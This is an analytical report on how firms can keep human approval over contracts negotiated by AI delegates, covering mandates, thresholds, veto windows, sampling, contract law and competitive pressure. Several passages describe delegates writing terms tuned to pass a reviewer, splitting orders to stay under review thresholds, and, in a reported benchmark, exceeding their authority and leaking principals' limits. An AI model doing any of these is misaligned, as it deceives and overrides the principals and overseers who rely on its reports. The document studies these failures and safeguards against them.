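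The FX Global Code, a voluntary set of principles that central banks and market participants first published in 2017, accepts last look but says dealers should use it only to check that a trade is valid and the price is still current. Under the Code, dealers should also tell clients how long a decision usually takes and whether price movements in either direction affect it, and should not use the client's request to guide their own trading during the window. Some dealers also apply the price check symmetrically, rejecting a trade after a large movement in either direction, which removes most of the option's value.

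Part of this carries over to human ratification. A buyer could promise to answer within two hours and not to show the supplier's offer to competing suppliers. Both sides could agree that either may leave if the price of copper moves by more than 5 per cent. But the limit on reasons for refusing does not fit, because a dealer is only checking whether a price is out of date, while the head of purchasing is deciding whether she wants the contract. If a price move were the only reason she could give for refusing, she could not reject a clause she had never agreed to.

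### Commitments that a person can still refuse

Some of the advantages that Wei Dai and others expect from AI coordination come from credible commitment. Suppose two hauliers would both benefit from sharing data on their routes, but each would benefit even more from receiving the other's data and sending nothing. Each could build a delegate that sends its data only if the other delegate's code contains the same rule. Once both sides have inspected the code, neither can gain by cheating. If a manager must approve the transfer, however, the other side can verify in advance only that the delegate will recommend it, not that the manager will approve it.

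This weakness grows with the number of parties. If ten hauliers must all ratify a shared plan, and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so, the plan has only about a 60 per cent chance of success.

A delegate that can bind itself at once may also get better terms. In Schelling's simplest case, both sides know each other's limits and the first to make a final offer wins, because the other can only take it or leave it. A delegate that had to wait for approval would lose to one that didn't. But Schelling also considered two final offers that cross in the post. Both sides are then committed to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. The same could easily happen to delegates that commit within milliseconds of each other, with the seller bound to a price of 75 and the buyer to 45. If the offers still needed human approval, they would be only proposals, and either side could retreat.

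The other side may also trust a ratified commitment more than one that a delegate made alone. A supplier learns little from inspecting the delegate's code if the refrigerator maker can replace the delegate tomorrow or argue in court that it exceeded its authority. A signature from the head of purchasing commits the company itself, along with its assets and reputation. Before spending €50,000 on tools for a custom compressor, a supplier would probably rather have her signature than a proof about the delegate's code. Putnam similarly argues that Robert Strauss, the American negotiator in the Tokyo Round of trade talks, could make more credible promises abroad because he could secure approval at home.

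How long a commitment has to last largely decides whether the trust gained from human approval outweighs the doubt before it. In a contract for a year's supply, two days of doubt before the signature matter little compared with twelve months of confidence after it. When two battery owners must rely on each other for the next ten seconds, a signature comes too late. The extra trust also depends on the principal scrutinizing the terms. A principal who discovers that she signed terms she never understood is still bound in most cases, but she will look for a way out.

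### Terms written to pass

A delegate that can predict its ratifier's answers will bring her fewer deals that she would refuse. Suppose the head of purchasing would accept 80 out of 100 drafts, and the delegate correctly predicts nine in ten of her acceptances and nine in ten of her refusals. If it submits only the drafts it expects her to accept, she sees 74 and refuses two. The refusal rate falls from 20 per cent to less than 3, and she has about a quarter fewer drafts to read. But the delegate also holds back eight drafts she would have signed, and she never hears of them. It also has only two refusals to learn from instead of twenty.

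The same predictions give the delegate a motive to write terms that will pass instead of terms that serve its principal. Suppose it can submit either of two contracts for 10,000 compressors. Under the first, each compressor costs €62 and the supplier bears the risk of copper prices. The head of purchasing would accept this contract 80 per cent of the time. Under the second, the price is €59, but a clause makes her firm pay when copper rises, which adds €5 per compressor on average. She would refuse this contract if she noticed the clause, but she notices it only one time in ten and otherwise signs because the price is low. The second contract passes 90 per cent of the time, although it costs her firm €20,000 more on average.

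This can happen without anyone intending it. If developers train a delegate on records of which contracts people approved, they reward it for drafts whose costs are hard to see. The supplier's delegate has a similar incentive. According to Putnam, negotiators often help each other win ratification, and a small concession that wins over a wavering ratifier can be more useful than a larger one that does not. So the supplier's delegate could get the deal approved by lowering the price, which the head of purchasing always checks, and then recover the money from her firm through the copper clause.

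An experienced human buyer learns what the finance director objects to and words contracts accordingly. An AI delegate could test thousands of wordings against a model of the director before submitting one. A fixed list of questions helps a reviewer notice omissions, but it would also show the delegates which subjects the reviewer never asks about.

One remedy is to judge delegates by what their contracts cost a year later instead of by how many pass. This is slow, and a rise in copper prices can make a sensible contract look bad. The firm can also withhold the ratifier's past decisions from the delegate, although the delegate then has less to learn from and will bring her more contracts that she refuses. The firm could add to each review a few questions that neither delegate has seen. The delegate could also occasionally submit a draft that it expects her to refuse, so that she can see what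 it has been leaving out.

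## Mandates, veto windows and review after the fact

The head of purchasing can keep some control over her delegate without reading every contract. She can approve limits beforehand, read only the largest deals, let deals take effect unless she objects, or check some deals later. Each method saves time but lets through errors that a careful reader might have caught.

### Limits approved in advance

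A contract within a mandate binds the principal at once, without waiting for approval, and an hour spent setting the mandate's limits may cover hundreds of deals. But a busy delegate needs a broad mandate. If it negotiates 100 deals a day and the principal can review only ten, she falls behind unless the mandate covers at least 90 of them.

A mandate that sets only a price cap and a delivery date leaves many choices to the agent. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, use the term *delegation envelope* for the set of actions an AI agent may take without asking. An action is inside the envelope only if the agent has understood the task, relied on acceptable information, used a permitted method and stayed within its authority. In their example, an employee needs a new flight because a meeting has moved. The agent may hold a seat without asking if the new flight is domestic,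 is in the same cabin and costs at most $200 more. It must also use the current travel policy and fares less than 15 minutes old. A flight chosen under last year's policy is outside the envelope even if it meets the price cap.

Since an agent often can't be certain that it meets all four conditions, Armesto and Kolb also define a probabilistic version, in which the agent acts alone only if it is confident enough that it meets them. The required confidence rises with the seriousness of the action. A firm might require 90 per cent before the agent holds a seat, which it can later release, and 99.9 per cent before it signs a contract. An agent that is 97 per cent sure would then hold the seat but ask before signing. This works only if the 97 per cent is accurate, and a language model may be overconfident. Armesto and Kolb have proposed the envelope but have not yet tested it.

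Limits may also have to cover what the delegate says during the talks. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025), a design for AI negotiation with human oversight, lets a purchasing delegate discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 but requires it to consult a person if the supplier asks for $62,000. The delegate may tell the supplier that the firm is exploring options, but it may not promise to order 500 units by Friday. Software checks each message for binding language before it is sent. The delegate also can't start bargaining until it has filled in most of a checklist, for example at least five of six items if the required share is 70 per cent. *GAIA* is a specification and reports no experiments.

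A delegate can still sign a bad deal that nobody thought to exclude, such as one for compressors at €58 that makes the buyer pay more whenever the price of copper rises. The head of purchasing can add a rule about copper afterwards, but the first contract already binds the firm.

### Mandates that the seller checks

A mandate protects the principal better if someone other than her delegate enforces it. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol, the seller and the payment companies enforce it. Under the specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shopper who is present sees the final basket and signs it, which is ordinary ratification. If she will be absent, she instead signs a set of constraints, such as running shoes in size 39 for at most €120, and a cryptographic key that identifies her agent. When the agent finds a pair, it signs the basket with that key and sends the seller the basket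 and the signed constraints. The seller's software checks the basket against the constraints before completing the sale, and the payment companies check the payment in the same way.

The protocol treats the agent itself as a potential attacker. Ordinary code must do the checking, and the screen where the shopper signs must not depend on a language model. The constraints should expire as soon as the task allows. The agent may not reuse them for a second purchase unless the first seller has rejected the original purchase, because otherwise it could buy five pairs of shoes on one signature.

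The signed constraints and the receipts can later serve as evidence in a dispute. They can prove that the shoes were size 39 and cost less than €120, but not that she wanted orange ones. A seller that checks a price limit may also learn how much she was willing to pay. By then it has already fixed the price of this basket, but it could store the limit for her next visit.

### Walmart's chatbot

Walmart has used preset limits for real contracts since 2021. It has more than 100,000 suppliers, and about a fifth of them had signed standard terms, often without negotiation, because a human buyer's time would have cost more than better terms were worth. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* (2022) describes how the company's Canadian business tried a chatbot on some of these suppliers, using software from Pactum. Walmart staff decided beforehand which concessions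 they would trade for which gains. For example, the chatbot could promise 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract, in return for later payment or a discount. A person answered for the supplier, at their own pace.

Of the 89 suppliers that took part, 64 per cent reached an agreement, against a target of 20 per cent. Negotiations took 11 days on average. Walmart saved an average of 1.5 per cent and extended its payment terms to an average of 35 days. After it expanded the system to three more countries, the share of suppliers reaching agreement rose to 68 per cent and the saving to 3 per cent. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation* gives a later range of 7 to 10 per cent for savings.

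The person who ran the project at Walmart co-wrote the 2022 article, and the pilot had no control group, so the savings figures are rough. In the pilot, 83 per cent of suppliers interviewed said the system was easy to use and that they liked being able to make counteroffers, but the interviews covered only suppliers that had reached a deal. *AI Powers Procurement at Walmart*, from ASCM, an association of supply chain professionals, raises the concern that less flexible terms may be unfair to suppliers.

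Walmart's results are good evidence that a mandate can produce agreements nobody would otherwise have negotiated. They are weaker evidence for skipping the final approval, because most of the labour Walmart saved was in the bargaining. The software can run 2,000 negotiations at once. If 68 per cent of them succeed, buyers would have 1,360 contracts to approve, which would take 68 hours at three minutes each. Five buyers could finish in less than two working days, adding less than a fifth to an 11-day negotiation.

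*How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that a human expert at the shipping company Maersk still approves the finished agreement, while Walmart's system settles restocking terms for cheap, frequently bought goods without human approval. Approval would take up a larger share of the total time if suppliers also used AI delegates, because the talks would then take minutes instead of 11 days.

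### Whether delegates keep to their limits

A delegate that writes its own messages and chooses its own moves can exceed its authority more easily than Walmart's chatbot, which followed structured scripts. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 language models in simulated negotiations over refunds, medical bills, rents and private sales. The test, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, gave every delegate two limits. For instance, a delegate might be free to accept a refund of $180 or more, have to ask its principal about anything from $150 up to $180, and have to refuse anything lower. A simple program played the principal and answered at once. In 30 per cent of the situations, it raised the lowest acceptable amount partway through.

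Depending on the model, delegates exceeded their authority in 2 to 23 per cent of negotiations, either by accepting an offer they should have asked about or by sharing a protected document. They accepted less than the lowest permitted amount in 1 to 26 per cent. After the principal tightened the limit, 13 per cent of the agreements met the old limit but not the new one. Of 13,755 agreements, 48 per cent broke at least one duty of loyalty, authority or confidentiality, with rates ranging from 18 to 96 per cent across models.

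All but one of the models revealed the principal's limit more often than they broke it. One delegate, disputing an internet bill, said its client would accept $145 or more, and it got exactly $145. To measure the effect of such remarks, Liu used a rule-based delegate that normally captured 70 per cent of the available gain. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the delegate's gain fell to zero. This is a worst case because the simulated opponent always exploited what it learned, and Liu notes that current AI opponents often don't.

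For one model, Liu also tried ordinary code that blocked binding steps outside the mandate. This prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did not stop the delegate from disclosing secrets. A firm can therefore enforce a spending limit without trusting the delegate, much as AP2 does, but it can't keep the limit secret in the same way. The head of purchasing could tell the delegate that her limit is €58 and keep the real one, €62, to herself, but the delegate would have to consult her more often.

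The test used only publicly downloadable models with at most 120 billion parameters, run with little or no step-by-step reasoning. The strongest commercial models may do much better, as they did in Liang and Xu's supply negotiations. However, the delegates in those negotiations had no secrets to keep from a hostile opponent.

### Reviewing only the large deals

A firm can also let small deals through and send large ones to a person. If p is the chance of a serious error, L the loss it would cause and c the cost of a review, then a review that catches every error is worth its cost when

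p × L > c.

If an agreement has a 0.5 per cent chance of error and a review costs $20, review is worthwhile only when the possible loss exceeds $4,000. If reviewers catch only half the errors, the threshold doubles to $8,000. If they also wrongly refuse 1 per cent of good deals, each of which would have earned a tenth of what an error costs, the threshold rises to about $13,300.

When reviewers catch fewer bad deals, fewer deals are worth reviewing. Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command 13.6 per cent of the time, and at that rate a deal would have to be worth about $29,400 to justify review. Nominal approval catches almost nothing, so hardly any deal is large enough to justify it.

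If one deal in twenty exceeds the threshold, the other nineteen take effect at once, and the head of purchasing has 95 per cent less to read. But the rule applies to each deal separately, so a delegate or a supplier can avoid review by splitting a large order. Suppose an order could lose the firm $40,000, and a $20 review would prevent $100 of expected loss. If the delegate splits the order into six, each could lose about $6,700, which is below the $8,000 threshold, and nobody reviews any of them. The delegate may do this without bad intent. If its developers rewarded it for closing deals quickly, it may have learned that smaller orders go through faster.

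Banks have dealt with the same problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and some customers split their deposits to stay under that amount. The law therefore makes it a crime to do so to avoid the report. A firm can add up all deals with the same supplier over a month and apply the threshold to the total. Armesto and Kolb similarly want limits on sequences of actions, because an institution may allow each of two steps but forbid the same person to take both.

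Errors that share a cause are harder to deal with. Suppose a delegate makes 1,000 deals, each with a possible loss of $3,000 and a 0.5 per cent chance of error. If the errors are independent, about five deals go wrong and the firm loses about $15,000. Now suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the delegate has misunderstood something that affects every deal. The average loss is still $15,000, but it comes from a one-in-200 chance of losing $3 million. A firm following the rule would review no deals in either case, because each deal is below the threshold. That is a serious mistake in the second case, because a reviewer who reads the first contract and has an even chance of noticing the misunderstanding prevents an expected loss of about $7,500 for $20.

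This second kind of error is likely with current delegates, since thousands of them may run on the same model with the same instructions. A firm should therefore also review some small deals, especially just after changing the model or the instructions.

### Taking silence as acceptance

A deal that needs ratification takes effect only if someone approves it, while a deal subject to a veto window takes effect unless someone objects in time. Zhu and colleagues only proposed such a window, but governments have used one for half a century at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping.

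Under the early shipping conventions, an amendment usually took effect only after two-thirds of the member states had formally accepted it. IMO's *Conventions* reports that states adopted amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea in six different years between 1966 and 1973, and that none received enough acceptances. In 1974 the states put all the changes into a new convention, which also introduced *tacit acceptance*. An amendment to most of its technical parts now takes effect unless more than a third of the member states, or states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object. States normally have two years to object, and never less than one.

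In a convention with 150 members, suppose 60 accept an amendment in writing, 10 object and 80 do nothing. The amendment fails under the old procedure, which requires 100 acceptances, but passes with the same responses under the new one, where blocking it takes more than 50 objections. A state that objects in time generally isn't bound by the amendment, even if it takes effect for the others.

Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. The time this saves can't be measured exactly because the earlier amendments never took effect, but it can be roughly estimated from changes to the IMO's own founding treaty, which still need explicit acceptance. According to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*, one set of changes adopted in November 1991 entered into force in December 2008. Another set, from November 1993, took nine years, according to the United Nations'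 *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization*. By this comparison, tacit acceptance saves 7 to 15 years, though that could be an overestimate if governments are in less of a hurry over the organisation's committees than over safety at sea. A third set, from December 2021, needs 117 acceptances and had eleven when PortNews reported on it.

A veto window helps an agreement only after negotiators have concluded it, and because silence then counts as acceptance, opponents have a strong reason to fight before the window opens. In October 2025 the IMO was about to vote on the Net-Zero Framework, which would put a price on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. If the IMO had adopted it, opponents would have had ten months under the usual procedure to gather enough objections. Lloyd's List reported that the United States asked for explicit acceptance instead, which would have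 required supporters to gather written acceptances from two-thirds of the parties. The session ended without a vote on adoption, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). The World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) reports that the member states put off the decision again in December 2026.

Governments have at least a year to consider a safety amendment, and they employ people to do it. A veto window for AI-made contracts would have to be much shorter, and the principal might not look at the contract before the window closes. Suppose the head of purchasing takes a day on average to get to a new contract, but sometimes much less or much more (an exponential distribution). The table compares three windows for a deal with a half-life of one day, such as spare space on a lorry.

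| Length of window | Chance that she looks in time | Value left when the window closes |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 15% | 89% |
| 1 day | 63% | 50% |
| 2 days | 86% | 25% |

A veto window short enough to save most of a deal's value gives the reviewer little chance to use her veto. If she can accept deals early, the ones she reads don't have to wait for the window to close. The window should count only working hours, because otherwise a delegate or a supplier could send contracts on Friday evening and the window could close before she reads them.

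A veto window also stops the backlog from growing when two more deals arrive each day than she can review, but at least two deals a day then bind her firm unread. If she reviews the most important ones first, that may be a worthwhile trade-off. But unless someone logs what she reads, the firm's records won't show which contracts she read and chose not to veto and which she never opened.

### Checking a sample

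The head of purchasing can let every contract take effect without waiting for approval, then read a random sample of whatever size she chooses. A sample is good at finding an error that the delegate keeps making. If 5 per cent of contracts contain the same bad clause, a sample of 59, which she could read in about three hours, has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If only 0.5 per cent are bad, she needs 598 contracts and about 30 hours for the same chance. Both sample sizes roughly double if she notices only half the bad clauses she reads.

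Sampling also teaches the delegate what she dislikes, and it can discourage a supplier from hiding clauses if the supplier knows she will stop buying from it when she finds one. But by the time she finds a bad contract, her firm has already signed it, along with similar ones outside the sample. Sampling therefore suits a firm that makes thousands of small deals and can absorb the bad ones, but it is a poor way to control one large contract a year.

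### Undoing a deal

A right to cancel makes later review more useful because a bad contract can still be cancelled when someone finds it. In the European Union, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. The seller gets the goods back and can usually resell them. The rule excludes goods made to order, food that spoils quickly and hotel rooms booked for a particular date, which the seller couldn't resell. It also doesn't protect businesses, which have to negotiate their own right to cancel.

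They would have to pay for the right to cancel, because it would otherwise be a free option that lasts longer than most approvals. By the earlier formula, a 14-day option at a daily volatility of 2 per cent is worth about 3 per cent of the deal, or €30,000 on a €1 million contract. That cost applies mainly to goods whose market price changes quickly. For a custom compressor, the supplier would worry more about the €50,000 it had spent on tools.

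Cancelling an agreement also becomes harder as others come to depend on it. If the refrigerator maker's delegate orders compressors in the morning and sells 2,000 refrigerators that need them by the afternoon, cancelling the compressor order may put the firm in breach of its sales contracts. Delegates could build such a chain of contracts, which used to take people weeks, before anybody has looked at the first one.

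The Singapore case *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows what happens when someone finds an error quickly but has no right to reverse it. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using software. In April 2017, Quoine failed to update part of its system after changing some passwords, so the exchange lost access to outside market prices and few normal offers remained. Quoine's software then forced two other customers to buy ether, a cryptocurrency, to close positions they had financed with loans. When it lacked market data, B2C2's software quoted a preset price of 10 bitcoin per ether, about 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received some 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether, which would normally have sold for about 12 bitcoin. No person on either side had approved the trades.

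Quoine noticed the trades the next day and reversed them. This review worked very well as a check for errors, but the exchange's own terms said that completed orders were irreversible. B2C2 sued, and in February 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal upheld the finding that Quoine had broken its contract. Quoine had argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 had known it. The court held that a program which always does what its code prescribes has no knowledge of its own, so it considered what the programmer knew or believed from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had not written the fallback price to exploit such a mistake. One of the five judges disagreed and would have let the reversal stand, since any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised that something had gone badly wrong.

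The majority's reasoning does not transfer easily to delegates that run on language models. Such a delegate may respond to a situation that nobody foresaw, and its developers can't say in advance what it will do. The practical lesson is that parties who want to be able to undo obvious errors should write that power into the contract. Stock exchanges have such rules. After the American "flash crash" of May 2010, exchanges cancelled thousands of trades whose prices had moved by more than 60 per cent. They chose that threshold only after the crash, and regulators later had them adopt clearer rules so that traders would know beforehand which trades would stand.

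### Contracts that nobody read

A principal can't usually escape a contract by pointing out that no person had read it. In the United States, 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999. Under section 14, the software agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. Another section lets a person undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave her no chance to correct them. This protects a customer who types 100 instead of 10, but not a principal whose own software agent makes the same mistake.

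The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for countries to enact. Under the model law, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, an automated system's actions count as those of the party that uses it. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

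Suppose the refrigerator maker buys 400 compressors every month and its delegate orders 40,000. The supplier knows the factory's size, so under this provision it might be unable to enforce the order. If the delegate instead agrees to pay €3 too much for each compressor, the order looks normal and the firm is bound. The provision would therefore protect the firm from absurd errors but not from ordinary bad terms. It is also unclear what the supplier "should have known" if its own delegate accepted the order in half a second.

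The law therefore already allows machine-speed contracts, and principals who want human ratification have to impose it themselves, which they can do by telling the other side that a delegate has no authority to sign. If they rely on a mandate instead, a cryptographic signature won't settle every legal question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical permission to act, but not whether anyone validly gave it legal authority or who is liable for the result. Courts answer such questions slowly and after the fact. B2C2 waited almost three years for a final ruling on trades that its software had made without human involvement. The paper proposes a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, together with legal rules that software checks at the moment of each act. This scheme would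 settle some of these questions before a deal closes, but governments would first have to build and recognise it.

### Approval by a model of the principal

With *predicted consent*, the firm trains an AI model on the principal's past decisions and lets it approve contracts in her place. Each decision takes seconds. Unlike a list of limits, the model can evaluate the whole contract and may detect that a low price comes with an unusual copper clause.

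How many errors pass depends on how well the model predicts her decisions. When the delegate in the earlier example screened drafts for her, two in every 100 got through even though she would refuse them. If an equally accurate model approves the drafts itself, those two bind her firm, so 1,000 drafts would produce 20 contracts she would have refused. Any wording the delegate has tuned to pass would also take effect without a person reading it.

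Relatives and doctors often do something similar when a patient can't communicate, trying to decide as the patient would have. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2006), in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, reviewed studies that compared such guesses with patients' own answers and found that the guesses were right 68 per cent of the time. An AI model with enough data might do better. But doctors use the practice because the patient can't answer, and that reason doesn't apply to a head of purchasing who is busy but can still be asked.

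A correct prediction would still not be consent in the ordinary sense. Ronald Dworkin (1977), in *Taking Rights Seriously*, argued that a hypothetical agreement is no agreement at all. If someone would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable, her willingness on Monday does not oblige her to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A model trained on her past decisions has the same weakness, because she may have learned something since she made them. She may also want to refuse for no reason that her record would reveal, and ratification gives her the right to do that.

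She could still give general consent beforehand by telling the firm to treat the model's approval as hers. Managers let a deputy sign for them in much the same way, though a deputy can explain a decision and lose his job over it. But this makes predicted consent a kind of mandate, in which the model's behaviour replaces written limits. She can tell what a €60 limit allows by reading it, but she can't read the model, and its limits may shift when someone retrains it.

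Predicted consent also deprives the model of new training data, because it learns from her decisions and she stops making them once it decides everything. To keep the model accurate, she would have to keep judging a random share of the contracts herself before seeing its answer. It would be safer to use the model only to choose which contracts she reads first. Those it predicts she would refuse, and those for which its predictions have low confidence, would come first, and the rest would wait for her or go through a veto window.

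### The methods compared

A firm can combine these methods. The refrigerator maker could ratify its yearly compressor contract, give the delegate a mandate to buy spare parts up to a monthly cap, and read a sample of those orders every month.

| Method | When the principal decides | Approval delay | Work for the principal | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | After seeing the final terms | Hours or days | Every deal | Those she misses |
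| Mandate | Before the negotiation | None within the limits | Setting limits and handling exceptions | Bad terms that no limit rules out |
| Threshold | After seeing the final terms, for large deals only | None for small deals | Large deals | Small errors, split orders, one flaw repeated across many deals |
| Veto window | Within a fixed period, if she looks | The whole window, unless she accepts early | As many deals as she chooses to read | Those in deals she doesn't reach in time |
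| Sampling | After the deal binds | None | A small share of deals | All those already signed; rare ones may stay hidden |
| Right to cancel | After the deal binds | None | Deals she checks before the right expires | Those she finds too late or can't afford to undo |
| Predicted consent | Once, when she authorises the model | Seconds | Training and checking the model | Deals the model wrongly expects her to accept |

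## Competitive pressure to drop human approval

A firm's choice among these methods also depends on its rivals. The head of purchasing may want to ratify every contract, but that becomes expensive if another refrigerator maker lets its AI delegate sign at once and gets the cheapest compressors each time. The argument that such pressure will remove human approval has four premises and a conclusion:

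1. Approval costs time.
2. Rivals who skip approval gain from the time they save.
3. The gain is large enough to matter.
4. No one can stop the others from skipping it.
5. So approval disappears, even where everyone would prefer to keep it.

Human approval takes time, so the argument that competition will push companies to drop it is strongest for deals that lose value fast. A company that skips approval gains little on a yearly compressor contract but much more on spare space in a lorry about to leave. Whether anyone can stop companies from skipping approval depends on courts, customers and governments.

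### The keep-or-drop game

Suppose two refrigerator makers each decide whether to keep human approval. The table shows what one firm gets, counting both its profit and its control over what it signs. The other firm faces the same numbers.

| | Rival keeps approval | Rival drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps approval | 3 | 1 |
| Firm drops approval | 4 | 2 |

Each firm earns one point more by dropping approval, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore drop it and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. A promise to keep approval doesn't help, because each firm still gains by breaking it.

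Now suppose courts make firms pay for damage from contracts that no person approved, and this costs a firm that drops approval 2 points on average. Dropping approval then yields 2 if the rival keeps it and 0 if the rival drops it, while keeping it still yields 3 and 1. Keeping approval is now better whatever the rival does, as it would be with any average liability cost above 1.

However, if a court checks only for a signature, firms can satisfy it without careful review. Suppose a firm has someone sign every contract unread, and the time this takes lowers its payoff by 0.1 points. The firm gets 3.9 against a careful rival and 1.9 against one that also signs unread, so nominal approval beats both careful approval and openly dropping approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of this outcome, in which people without meaningful control stay in the chain merely to absorb liability. To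 prevent it, courts would have to ask whether the person who signed had a real chance to understand the terms.

Trading partners can also press firms to keep approval. If many suppliers insist on a human signature, a firm that drops approval alone might get only 2.5 instead of the original 4, with the other payoffs unchanged. Each firm then does better to match its rival, keeping approval if the rival keeps it (3 against 2.5) and dropping it if the rival drops it (2 against 1). Both "all keep" and "all drop" are now stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm should keep approval only if it thinks the probability that its rival will do so is above two-thirds, so a rumour that the rival has stopped could be enough to end the practice. If the suppliers also moved their business to the firm that still signs, its payoff of 1 would rise, and above 2 it would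 keep approval whatever its rival did.

The game assumes that both firms are better off when both keep approval. If software catches more bad contracts than a tired reviewer, each firm might get a payoff of 3.5 when both drop approval. They would still drop it, but nobody would have reason to regret the result. Evidence that firms are abandoning approval therefore doesn't prove that the race is harmful.

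### Schulman's leash

In a short talk, *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2023), OpenAI co-founder John Schulman argued that if AI systems come to outperform people at nearly every job, there will be strong economic incentives to let them run whole companies. Such companies might operate much faster, because AI systems decide quickly and don't need the motivation and pay that people do. He thought the same could happen in armies and governments.

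Schulman proposed a "leash", a limit that the AI system enforces on itself. Before any consequential action, such as a large transaction or firing someone, it would have to ask a person for approval. The person would have to understand the reasons for the action and its costs and benefits, not just press "Okay", so the system might have to teach her the background and quiz her.

The quiz directly addresses nominal approval, but it slows approval and so increases what a rival gains by skipping it. If the lesson and quiz take 15 minutes per contract, the head of purchasing can approve two contracts instead of ten in her daily half-hour. Building the limit into the AI system makes approval harder to skip, because a firm has to find a system without the limit rather than simply change its office rules. The decision to keep the limit then rests largely with a few AI developers, whom a government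 can watch more easily than thousands of firms. But the developers also compete for customers, and anyone can retrain a published model to remove the limit.

Schulman called his idea "deeply flawed" and expected a lot of pressure to remove the leash because it slows things down. He worried even more that regulators would use it too widely. New York's subway trains still have conductors, he said, because their union lobbied for them, and other occupations could seek the same protection from AI. The public would then lose many of the benefits of AI. A rule about consequential actions therefore needs a definition of "consequential" narrow enough to resist such lobbying, but Schulman offered only examples. He saw an immediate use for the leash, since an assistant that asks before spending money or sharing a password helps protect its user from fraud.

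### Erosion of control

The game treats the decision as a single choice, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a gradual "erosion of control". Managers who refuse to rely on AI fall behind competitors who do. AI systems first write emails, then run projects and later whole supply chains. Once they set the pace, other firms need more AI to keep up. People lose the skills to take over again, and switching the systems off becomes as disruptive as switching off the power grid. People hand over authority through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money, without ever deciding to give it up.

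The payoffs in this game can also change after the firms have chosen. Suppose both firms dropped approval years ago and let their experienced reviewers go. Hiring and training new ones would lower each firm's payoff by 1.5 points, so if both restored approval, each would get 1.5 instead of 3. Both would now rather continue without approval, which gives them 2 each, even though they would have preferred to keep it at the start. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that extended use of AI weakens the abilities that oversight requires, which would make approval harder to restore.

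The argument is plausible, but Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a sequence of events without measuring how fast it happens or how much the slower firms lose. They also treat reliance on AI as all or nothing. A firm can let AI find suppliers, bargain and draft the contract, and still have a person sign it. When a deal keeps its value for weeks, the firm gets most of the benefit of using AI this way, and its rivals would gain little more by dropping the human signature.

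### Security teams

Corporate security teams are under more time pressure than almost any other buyer of AI agents. SC Media's *The agentic SOC*, which draws on Google's claims, reports that AI agents can cut an investigation from half an hour to a minute. If an analyst then needs ten minutes to approve the response, the whole process falls from 40 minutes to 11, but removing the approval would cut it to one.

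Some companies have already stopped involving people in part of their security work. At a conference in March 2026, a Google Cloud executive called human involvement in many defence processes "just too slow" against an attack by AI agents, according to IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026). PayPal's head of security said his company had gone without human involvement in some cases where confidence was high.

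Others still want a person to decide. The head of security at Nationwide, a British building society, told the conference that he would not let an agent lead his defence today, but that he had to prepare for it because criminals would use the technology. The security company Darktrace surveyed 1,540 people in 14 countries in October and November 2025, according to its report *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Of the respondents, 70 per cent said AI in their operations could act only with human approval, and 14 per cent let it take some corrective actions alone. Darktrace's *Cybersecurity Operations* adds that 74 per cent were limiting AI's autonomy until they could better understand its decisions.

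Campus Technology's *AI Attacks Push Organizations Toward Autonomous Cybersecurity Defense* (2026) reports a later survey by another vendor, Kai, which found that 32 per cent of organisations allowed automated fixes without human approval. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so their figures do not show a rise from 14 to 32 per cent. Both companies sell security products.

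The failures of AI tools give teams a reason for caution. WICPA's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* (2026) reports that, in a survey by the training company SANS, the share of professionals using AI in their security strategy rose from 50 to 78 per cent in a year. Over the same period, the share reporting significant shortcomings in how AI detected and handled threats rose from 45 to 63 per cent.

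Teams that give up approval seem to start with actions they can undo. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act* (2026), a vendor's account, reports that most of them first have an analyst approve each recommendation, then let the AI act within set limits once it has a good record. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac of the company Dariel suggests letting AI isolate a single laptop with little or no approval. A firm might accept having to reverse 1 or 2 per cent of such actions because they were mistakes. He would require approval for some actions that are hard to undo and forbid others.

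An executive at the software company Snyk proposed deciding when to remove the person by recording the AI's decisions, having a reviewer say whether she would have made the same ones, and measuring how close the agreement comes to 100 per cent. This is sensible if the reviewer decides before she sees the AI's answer. If she sees it first, she can reach 100 per cent agreement by approving everything, so the least careful reviewers will produce the highest scores.

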